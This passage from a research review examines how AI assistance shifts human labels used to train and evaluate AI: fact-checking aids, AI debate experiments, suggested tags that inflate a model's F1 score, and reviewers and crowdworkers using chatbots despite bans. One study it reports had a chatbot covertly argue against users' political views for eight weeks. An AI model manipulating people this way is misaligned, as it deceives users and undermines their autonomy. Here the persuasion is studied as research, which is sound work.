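The researchers then repeated the quotation condition with more ratings per sentence and took majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised the total for all 1,918 from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice than those in the first round. They acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

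A third round suggests that practice contributed a lot to raters' accuracy. By then, individual raters without AI help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the hard sentences they reached 74.1%, about the same as less practiced raters had reached with quotations. When the researchers sent the hard sentences to majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. The benefit of quotations had shrunk from two percentage points to 0.2, which was not significant. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, significantly worse than unassisted raters.

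The most likely explanation is that practiced raters had learned to find the evidence that the assistant had previously found for them. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the researchers compared successive rounds from one pool and didn't track individual raters, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Motivation may have a similar effect. In a separate test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus, raters who saw quotations were right on 72.4% of the hard sentences and unassisted raters on 68.9%, and the difference was no longer significant. Raters still followed the AI's mistaken verdicts despite the bonus.

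Every form of assistance also made raters slower per sentence, and quotations were among the slower forms. A developer with skilled fact-checkers might therefore get more from the same money by paying for extra unassisted ratings. Quotations may still be worth the time for new raters, or on topics where even experienced raters can't find the evidence.

### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

Debate between two AIs is another way to keep a single AI verdict from dominating. Its supporters expect a false claim to be harder to defend when an opponent is looking for flaws in it. Experiments often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for whichever side the researchers assign.

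Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate and a single AI adviser on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics. Each person judged a claim, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, and judged it again. The AIs were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o given relevant reference sources, and people could question them between rounds. A session took about 11 minutes.

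Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both skeptics and people with mainstream views. The single adviser raised skeptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to about 56%. People were also less overconfident after a debate than after a session with one adviser.

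The single adviser did badly largely because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. When people started out right and a mistaken adviser argued against them, only 49% kept the right answer. Combining the researchers' figures, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they would respond in the same way to an adviser that was right more often, their accuracy would be

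37% + p × 47 points

where p is the share of claims on which the adviser is right. This reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. An adviser as accurate as the AI fact-checker in the DeepMind study was on all its sentences would then beat debate, and one as accurate as that system was on the hard sentences would not. The calculation is rough, because the claims an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. But it suggests that debate is most useful where the AI is often wrong, or where a developer can't rule out that it will argue for the wrong side.

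A newer study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain from debate. It included 507 people across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Each chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a debate, and chose again. One pair was about whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants were not allowed to consult outside sources.

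Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% because about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the false statements were written to fit those beliefs. Among 80 people who heard a single AI advocate instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

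Accuracy in the debate group started so low that even random changes of mind would have raised it. But 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched away from it. With a single advocate, the two rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. Debate therefore seems to have moved people selectively toward the truth, but the evidence comes from only 23 people who changed their minds. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance in groups this small. Experts had also not checked the statements, so some of the reference labels may be wrong.

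Combining people's answers also helped. When the researchers grouped raters who had read the same debate in threes and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Why debate failed in the fact-checking study

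Jain and colleagues also tried debate. Their raters did slightly worse with it than without it, but the difference was not significant. The three experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | The debaters | Format | What else raters could use | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy with or after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, not trained to argue both sides | One written case for each verdict, with no replies | Web search | 67.3% | 64.9% |
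| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with reference sources | Three rounds, with questions from the rater | Their own knowledge and the debaters' answers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Three short rounds | Their own knowledge only | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The raters' access to other information is probably the most important difference. The fact-checkers could search the web, so they learned less from a debate that they couldn't have found themselves. The participants in the newest study had only their own knowledge of an unfamiliar topic. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the earlier research they review fits this explanation. Debate helped in the experiments where debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. The results were inconsistent when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

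The format may also have mattered. The fact-checkers saw two complete AI reports, twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Neither report replied to the other, so false arguments were not directly challenged. Debate did not significantly change these raters' accuracy whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong, which suggests that many of them ignored the debate. The AI was also unsure about these sentences, so it may have had little basis for arguing the correct side convincingly.

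The studies also measured the effect differently. The fact-checking study compared separate groups of people, while the other two compared each person's answers before and after the debate. A second look at a question might improve an answer even without AI. But people with a single adviser also got a second look, and their accuracy didn't rise overall, so extra thinking time is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so which mattered most is still uncertain.

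A preference rater who can search the web is in a position closer to that of the fact-checkers. The positive results are therefore more relevant to rating answers on specialist topics, where a search may not be enough, than to rating answers on everyday topics.

### When a person and an AI together beat both

In most of these studies, people did better with the right kind of help than without it. A developer also needs to know whether people with help did better than the AI alone, because labels from an AI alone are much cheaper. The broadest evidence on this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

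On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This does not mean that AI made people worse, because a team could do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tended to beat both members when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when it was better than people.

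Most of those experiments predate current AI models, but newer ones have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis in which AI agents find and add new experiments, reports an average of −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. As AI improves, people should outperform it on fewer tasks, so one would expect a negative average.

The fact-checking study fits this pattern closely. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI did better than people, even those with assistance. On the 280 hard sentences, people did better than the AI, and the quotations helped them, at least before they had practice. Routing therefore works by finding the part of a dataset where people still have an advantage. The CriticGPT study fits less neatly, because whether the team beat the AI depends on what a developer measures. The team did no better than the AI at listing real bugs but made fewer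 false bug reports.

The negative average may partly reflect how researchers usually run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when people saw the AI's explanations and found out whether their answers were right, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when people saw explanations without that feedback. Because this finding compares separate studies and no experiment varied the feedback, other differences between the studies could explain it. If it holds up, explanations may mislead raters less once they have learned how often the AI is wrong.

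### From correct answers to preferences

These experiments test only the factual part of a preference judgment, and a rater who gets the facts right may still prefer the same answer as before. In the paracetamol example, suppose that 90% of raters who know the correct dose prefer Answer A, and that 30% of those who don't know it prefer A for its brevity. If quotations raise the share who know the dose from 67% to 73%, as they raised accuracy on the hard sentences, the share who prefer A rises from 70.2% to 73.8%. The six-point gain in accuracy produces a gain of only 3.6 points in preference because knowing the dose changes only some raters' choices. Fact-checking experiments don't measure how often knowing a fact changes a rater's choice. The calculation also assumes that the quotation doesn't change how raters weigh accuracy against warmth, which a fact-checking task can't test.

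The summary experiments include a rating of overall quality, which is closer to a preference. Raters gave the model's summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 with critiques. Saunders and colleagues had no correct rating to compare these with, and the lower scores may reflect real flaws that raters had missed or an excessive focus on flaws after reading a list of them. Critiques would change a preference between two answers only if they affected one answer's rating more than the other's. For example, they might lower the longer answer's rating more because it contains more claims to criticize. Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment with comparisons, but found it harder to work with and chose flaw-finding instead.

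None of these studies compared a model trained on assisted labels with one trained on unassisted labels. McAleese and colleagues call that the ideal test but say it would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but they also gave a version of the shared-error argument as a reason to doubt this. If critics add consistent biases of their own, labels with fewer errors could still train a worse model.

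## Experiments on judgments that have no single correct answer

Questions such as whether a reply is too blunt, or which theme best describes a remark, have no reference label to check answers against. Researchers can still compare assisted labels with unassisted ones, which shows how much assistance changed the labels but not whether it improved them.

### Suggested tags for conversations about vaccines

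*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) made this comparison with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, people read excerpts from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and ticked every theme that applied. Community workers had drawn up the 20 themes, which included "Getting back to normal" and "Basing decisions on data". Careful readers can tag such remarks differently, and agreement in a trial run was low to medium. Five people therefore tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

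A control group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw a list of tags that GPT-4 had chosen, labeled "Suggested tags:". A third group saw the label "Suggested tags from AI:" instead. A fourth group saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted among the options. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and again with conversations from Boston and a different list of themes.

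Participants who saw suggestions took longer, although the researchers had expected suggestions to save time. They spent an average of 66 seconds per excerpt with highlighted tags and 78 with a plain list, compared with 54 for people without suggestions. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering whether the suggestions were helpful, which only the assisted groups were asked. Assisted participants also felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better. They did about as well as the control group on built-in comprehension checks, but these would catch only gross inattention because the researchers had chosen checks that nearly everyone answered the same way.

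The suggestions had a large effect on the tags. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the human group also gave, by how many of the five people had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| People who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
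| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts and was the least common of the three personal motives on the list. With a plain list of suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second. A health department could conclude from the first result that data hardly mattered to these New Yorkers, and from the second that it mattered a good deal.

Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. They took about as long (79 seconds), found the suggestions about as helpful, and still gave more than 80% of GPT-4's tags. The notice gave no information about how often the suggestions were wrong. Even a warning about errors may not be enough, since such a warning did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study.

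Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) saw a similar shift within one group of people, who labeled one dataset on their own and then corrected an AI's labels on another. In the second round, they agreed with one another much more and used the labels in different proportions. The AI's labels didn't shift similarly between the two datasets, so differences between the texts probably don't explain the change, although practice may have contributed.

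This can happen even if people accept nothing they disagree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with an opinionated AI assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Suggested tags could work the same way. If several themes loosely fit an excerpt, a person will mostly consider the ones on the screen and may find them reasonable. This is only a plausible explanation, because the writing study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect.

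### How a model's score can rise when the model hasn't changed

Developers often test an AI system by comparing its labels with human ones. A common score for this is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's tags that the human labels confirm. Recall is the share of the human tags that the model also gave. F1 is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

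GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted group's tags, but 0.79 when the same output was measured against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The largest increase was on the theme "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives a tag to 20 excerpts and the unassisted group gives it to 10, with three excerpts in common. Precision is 3/20, or 15%, and recall is 3/10, or 30%, so F1 is 0.20. A new group then sees the model's suggestions, accepts 14 of the 20, and adds the tag to three other excerpts. This group has tagged 17 excerpts, including 14 that the model tagged. Precision is now 14/20, or 70%, and recall is 14/17, or 82%, so F1 is 0.76.

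The model's tags are the same in both calculations. Every time people accept a suggestion that an unassisted group would not have made, the scoring counts one of the model's errors as correct. In this example people rejected nearly a third of the suggestions, so a developer could see them regularly overrule the model and still get an inflated score.

The higher score might be closer to the truth. People with 20 themes to keep in mind may overlook some that fit, and a suggestion could remind them. But the assisted labels can't be used to check this, because the model helped produce them. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with unassisted people. This could be because both models are more thorough than people, but it could equally be because both interpret a theme differently from people, a possibility Schroeder and colleagues raise.

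The same inflation can occur when a developer tests an AI rater against preference labels from people who saw its verdicts. That is a reason to keep some unassisted labels for evaluation, even if the training labels are assisted.

### Who corrects the AI and who accepts its answer

Some people defer to an AI much more than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 participants, using a task that did have correct answers. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the "AI" answers themselves to control the errors.

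About 1,230 of the participants had earlier answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. The skeptics among them caught more wrong figures than the people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the people who liked AI, so an ordinary crowd may be fairly trusting of AI. However, the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and skeptics may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure.

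The design of the task had smaller effects. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made them accept more of the AI's figures, both correct and incorrect, and their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect, and it did not matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all incorrect.

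Questions of taste have no correct answer, so skepticism can't make a rater more accurate in the same sense, but it would probably still affect how far the rater's labels move toward the AI's. Assisted preference labels would then partly reflect how much each rater trusts AI rather than which answer the rater prefers. The effect of extra work probably also applies to questions of taste. If a rating tool requires a written justification only when the rater overrules the AI, it gives the rater a reason to accept the AI's judgment.

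### How good unassisted crowds are

Unassisted crowdworkers have served as the standard so far, but they may be a poor one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as judging whether a text contains moral rhetoric. The three researchers coded the texts independently, as did 13 AI models and 165 crowdworkers, all using the same written instructions. The researchers were doctoral students with a background in political science but no training or practice in these tasks. They disabled copying and pasting for the crowdworkers to make it harder to consult a chatbot.

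They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The adjustment for chance matters most when one answer is rare. On one of the 14 tasks, pairs of coders gave the same answer 90% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.37 because few texts deserved a "yes" and the coders would often have agreed by chance.

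On 20 texts from each study, the AI models had an average alpha of 0.329 with the three coders, while the crowdworkers had 0.199. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. Both alphas are low partly because half of the texts were the ones on which the models disagreed most. The coders also didn't agree very well with one another. On random samples of 100 texts, their average alpha was 0.61 for the seven more reliable tasks and 0.28 for the other seven, and nearly all the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

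If an AI matches careful readers better than a crowd does, moving the crowd's labels toward the AI's might also move them toward the careful readers' labels. The evidence for this has weak points. The three coders were the researchers themselves, and members of a trained team would probably have agreed with one another more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have suited AI models. The researchers found similar agreement between AI and people when they used the original instructions from three other projects, but they didn't repeat the crowd comparison for those projects.

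A small test with five subject specialists was less favorable to AI. On texts where the models mostly agreed with one another, the specialists agreed with the models 90% of the time and with the crowd 68% of the time. On texts that divided the models, the specialists agreed with the crowd more often (66%) than with the models (56%). This reversal is partly an artifact of the test, because models that split almost evenly on a yes-or-no question will match any given answer only about half the time. Still, the models' advantage came from the texts they mostly agreed on, and preferences that depend on taste are more like judgments of the texts that divided them.

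### Better judgment or greater uniformity

Agreement is better evidence of good judgment when people reach it independently. Nakamura and colleagues' coders and AI models never saw each other's answers, so their agreement probably reflects something in the texts or the instructions. The people who tagged conversations about vaccines all saw the same suggestions, so they would have agreed more even if the suggestions had been arbitrary, provided they accepted enough of them. A developer who sees agreement rise after adding an assistant can't infer from this that the labels are better.

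Hiding the AI's verdict may not stop the AI from influencing annotators. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts, some with explanations from ChatGPT. The explanations gave ChatGPT's reasoning and highlighted words but left out its verdict, which annotators could often guess from the rest. Agreement rose, most of all among legal experts, and annotators showed signs of moving toward ChatGPT's answers.

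Clearer instructions can also increase agreement without AI help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, the coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement among crowdworkers rose from 0.05 to 0.36, but the share of their answers that matched the coders' rose only from 60% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is weak because the two groups had just 10 and 12 crowdworkers, but it illustrates how people can become more consistent without clearly getting closer to an outside standard.

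Unclear instructions may also have made the suggestions in the vaccine experiment more influential. The theme "Reducing barriers" was listed as a positive role of community organizations, but its definition was mentioning a barrier, and its example was a person whose doctor wouldn't listen. Someone puzzled by that definition has good reason to look at the suggested tags. A developer who wants more agreement should therefore try fixing the instructions before adding an assistant.

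Disagreement between raters can be worth keeping when they are judging preferences. Suppose two answers to a question about paracetamol are both accurate, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the warmer one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap between the answers' scores is about 0.4. If an assistant's suggested verdict raises the number who choose the warmer answer to 90, the gap becomes 2.2, and the reward model represents a strong preference for warmth when people are in fact divided. A count of majority votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant suggested the answer that most raters already preferred.

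It would be worse if the AI consistently took the side of one demographic group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some reassurance. Across four annotation tasks and three AI models, the best predictor of whether an AI agreed with people was how much the people disagreed among themselves, and demographic differences mattered less. But even without demographic bias, a single suggested verdict can match only one side of a divided group.

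### Changing a label without changing an opinion

If assistance changed raters' opinions, it could also affect the labels they later give without it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

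The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, since months of casual chatbot use may do little to the labels raters give unaided. But the finding may not apply to judgments such as how formal an answer should be, because many raters have no settled view on that, while the participants already had a view on the policy.

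The result is much less informative about assistance built into the rating tool. A chatbot user may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, and Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. A rater whose tool shows AI output on every item has to deal with it as part of the job, which is closer to the open conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because it could produce more information faster. That advantage would matter if the assistant writes long arguments but would hardly matter if it only suggests a few tags.

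These studies also measured opinions, while the annotation experiments measured choices people made while looking at a suggestion. A rater could accept plausible suggestions on hundreds of items without changing their opinions. A developer who surveyed raters and found no change in their views could therefore still have a dataset with many shifted labels.

Asking raters whether they are happy with the assisted result may not reveal the problem either. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted found the writers more opinionated and more positive when they had used AI. The writers objected to many such distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning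 about them. Raters who let an AI draft the comments that accompany their labels might likewise approve wording that overstates how strongly they feel.

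## What happens when assistance is banned, permitted or asked about

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which AI output people saw. A developer who relies on rules has much less control, because raters can ignore a ban, misread a permission, or leave AI use off a disclosure form. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such rules comes from scientists who review papers and from paid survey participants, rather than from preference raters.

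### A randomized trial of two rules

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026, asks researchers to score other researchers' submissions. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organizers to test two rules on its reviewers, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help from it.

Peer review is in some ways a close analogy to preference labeling. Reviewers and raters both read something that someone else wrote, score it and justify the score. Several people judge each item, their judgments mix facts with opinions about what matters, and there is no reference label to check them against. The incentives are less alike. Reviewers are specialists who serve their own field, and the conference could reject their own papers if it caught them breaking the ban. Raters are mostly contractors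 who work through many items for pay. Reviewers also score one paper at a time, while raters compare two answers. The trial is therefore better evidence about how a rule affects judgments than about how many contractors would obey it.

The ban covered the use of language models at every stage of reviewing, except inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a language model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. They could not delegate their judgment by asking a model to assess the paper's quality, find its strengths or weaknesses, suggest points or questions to raise, or write the review.

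Under a rule like ICML's, a rater comparing the paracetamol pair could ask a chatbot what a medical term means, but not which answer is better. It's unclear whether the rater could ask if 6 grams is a safe dose, because ICML's policy didn't mention checking technical correctness.

Authors could insist on the ban, and those of 29% of papers in the main track did. Reviewers also stated a preference, and half of them accepted either policy. The researchers randomized only where people had left the choice open, and they did so in two ways:

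- **By paper.** Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 to the ban, so that only reviewers under the ban judged them. The other 15,191 could have reviewers of both kinds.
- **By reviewer.** Among reviewers who accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed AI help, they placed 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

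| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Rated quality of review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

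The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or acceptance. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy. The senior researchers who oversaw the process also rated those reviews slightly higher in the comparison of papers, but not in the comparison of reviewers. About half of that difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They point to an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A developer who grades raters on their written justifications could likewise favor AI-assisted ones because they are longer.

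Individual judgments may have changed even though the average was stable. If AI help raised some papers' scores and lowered others' by as much, the average score and the acceptance rate would stay the same, but the conference would accept different papers. In a preference dataset, changes in ranking matter most, because each label records which of two answers was preferred. The spread of scores was also similar under the two policies, so AI help probably didn't make scores more extreme in general, but the papers' ranking could still have changed.

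### How many reviewers broke the rules

After the conference made its decisions, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey. Of 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% reported using a language model anyway. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly disallowed. They had asked for ideas for feedback or questions (24.2%), had the model draft an outline or part of the review (16.2%), or asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). In addition, 40.7% had used AI to check technical correctness, the use the policy didn't mention.

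These figures don't show that permission leads to more rule-breaking than a ban. Any use broke the ban, while only certain uses broke the permissive policy. Most reviewers also hadn't been assigned their policy at random. The true rates are uncertain too. Fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey, the researchers excluded people the conference had already caught, and 9.7% of respondents weren't sure which policy had applied to them. The conference's automated check flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, because it could detect only one kind of violation.

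Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the policy allowed. Some of this use affected more than wording. One reviewer said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

The ban still changed what people did. Of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used AI, 61.7% cited the policy. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through a commercial text classifier. It labeled 48.2% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive policy. Such classifiers make mistakes, but these results suggest that the ban reduced AI use without coming close to ending it. A developer with a similar ban would store a mixture of assisted and unassisted labels as "unassisted".

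### The effect of a rule and the effect of AI

The trial measured the effect of changing a conference's policy, which is different from the effect of a reviewer using AI. A policy can change scores only by changing what some reviewers do, so if reviewers had used AI equally often under both policies, the trial would have found no difference in scores, however strongly AI use affected scores.

Under certain assumptions, simple division converts one effect into the other:

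effect of using AI = effect of the policy ÷ difference in the share of reviewers who used AI

For example, suppose using AI raises a reviewer's score by 0.2 points, and half of all reviewers use AI only because of the permissive policy. The average score then rises by 0.1 points. Dividing this increase by 0.5, the share of reviewers who changed their behavior, recovers the 0.2-point effect.

In the comparison of reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071. The answer depends heavily on how one measures the difference in AI use.

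| Measure of AI use | Difference between the policies | Interval for the effect of using AI on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own reports (91.5% against 22.5%) | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Text classified as human-written (48.2% against 35.4%) | 13 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |

Papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an effect of 0.1 would be minor, but an effect of 0.5 could decide whether the conference accepts a paper. Whether the trial rules out a large effect of AI on the average score therefore depends on which measure of AI use is more accurate.

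Neither measure fits well. The self-reports come from volunteers, most of whom were not randomly assigned their policy. People who asked for the ban were probably more likely to obey it, so 69 points may be too large for the reviewers in the trial. The text figures come from those reviewers, but a reviewer who used AI only to understand the paper could still write a review that looks human-written, so 13 points may be too small. That figure also has a margin of error of about six points. If the true figure were seven points, the interval would widen to about ±1.

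The division also needs assumptions that the trial couldn't test. The policy must affect scores only through AI use, which would be false if a ban led people to read more carefully. The ban must not have led anyone to use AI who would otherwise have avoided it. One reviewer's AI use must not affect another's score, although reviewers discuss papers with one another. The calculation also treats AI use as yes or no, so someone who polished one sentence counts the same as someone who delegated the whole review. Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies only to reviewers whose AI use the policy changed, not to those who would have used AI under both policies or neither.

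NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed a 2026 experiment to measure the effect of AI help more directly by varying the help from paper to paper. Each volunteer reviewer works without AI on some papers, with an open-ended AI assistant on others, and with a more structured assistant on the rest. The reviewing site logs every exchange with the assistant, and the people who assess the reviews don't know which kind of help the reviewer had. Reviewers could still consult an outside chatbot on the unassisted papers or ignore the assistant on the others, but the organizers would know how much they had used the supplied assistant.

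### What workers report and what their chat logs contain

A rule that permits AI help normally relies on people to report it. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with records of actual use. Of the 504 Prolific workers they asked, 11.3% said they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a study on the platform.

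Another 1,996 workers answered through a method that hides individual responses. In its simplest form, one group sees three harmless statements and a second group sees the same three plus "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." People report only how many statements are true, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.20 and the second 1.34, about 14% of the second group must have counted the extra statement. The actual estimate was 14.2% (confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%). It did not differ statistically significantly from the result of direct questioning, so there was no clear sign that secrecy made people more willing to admit AI use.

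Another 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, donated their chat histories and Prolific records. An AI classifier found that 68.4% of them had, during a study, at least one conversation in which ChatGPT answered a question or contributed materially to a response.

Most of them had done so rarely. Only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%, involved this kind of help, and the rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years. Twenty-one workers made 64% of the affected submissions. In 40% of cases, the help consisted of a single exchange.

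Of the affected submissions, 52.6% included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55.1% included help with something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. Preference labels fall into both categories because they are choices that express an evaluation. Prolific's optional check for AI use covers only open-ended answers, so it would not examine a rater's choice between two responses.

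Breaking a ban also rarely led to lost payment. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, almost exactly the rate for the others. In 60 cases with a payment decision, the chat log contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. A low rejection rate is therefore not evidence that raters worked alone.

The logs cover only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. They also record what ChatGPT wrote but not what the worker submitted. The researchers checked the classifier against one person's judgments of 100 submissions and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect).

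### Why 11% and 68% are not directly comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude that 68% of workers use AI and only 11% admit it, because the two figures describe different people. The donors had to be regular ChatGPT users, while only 63.4% of the workers whom the researchers later surveyed again used ChatGPT weekly. Suppose that 68.4% of all weekly users had used it on a study and that nobody else ever had. The share among all workers would then be

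63.4% × 68.4% = 43%

This is still about three times the estimate from the secret method, so the difference in ChatGPT habits explains only part of the gap.

Experience and memory could explain some of the rest. The donors had an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and a single conversation during any of them was enough to count. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question during a study in 2023 may have forgotten it, or may not think of it as help with the study. The donors had also agreed to share their data twice, and more of them lived in the United States.

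The gap shows that asking workers about lifetime use can miss much of it, though it doesn't prove that they lie. Asking about each item right after the rater judges it relies less on memory but still depends on honesty.

### Asking people not to use AI

An older pair of experiments illustrates how instructions can affect what people do and what they admit. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid Prolific workers to summarize medical abstracts, which is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). When workers were given no instructions about AI, roughly a third of the summaries appeared to come from a language model.

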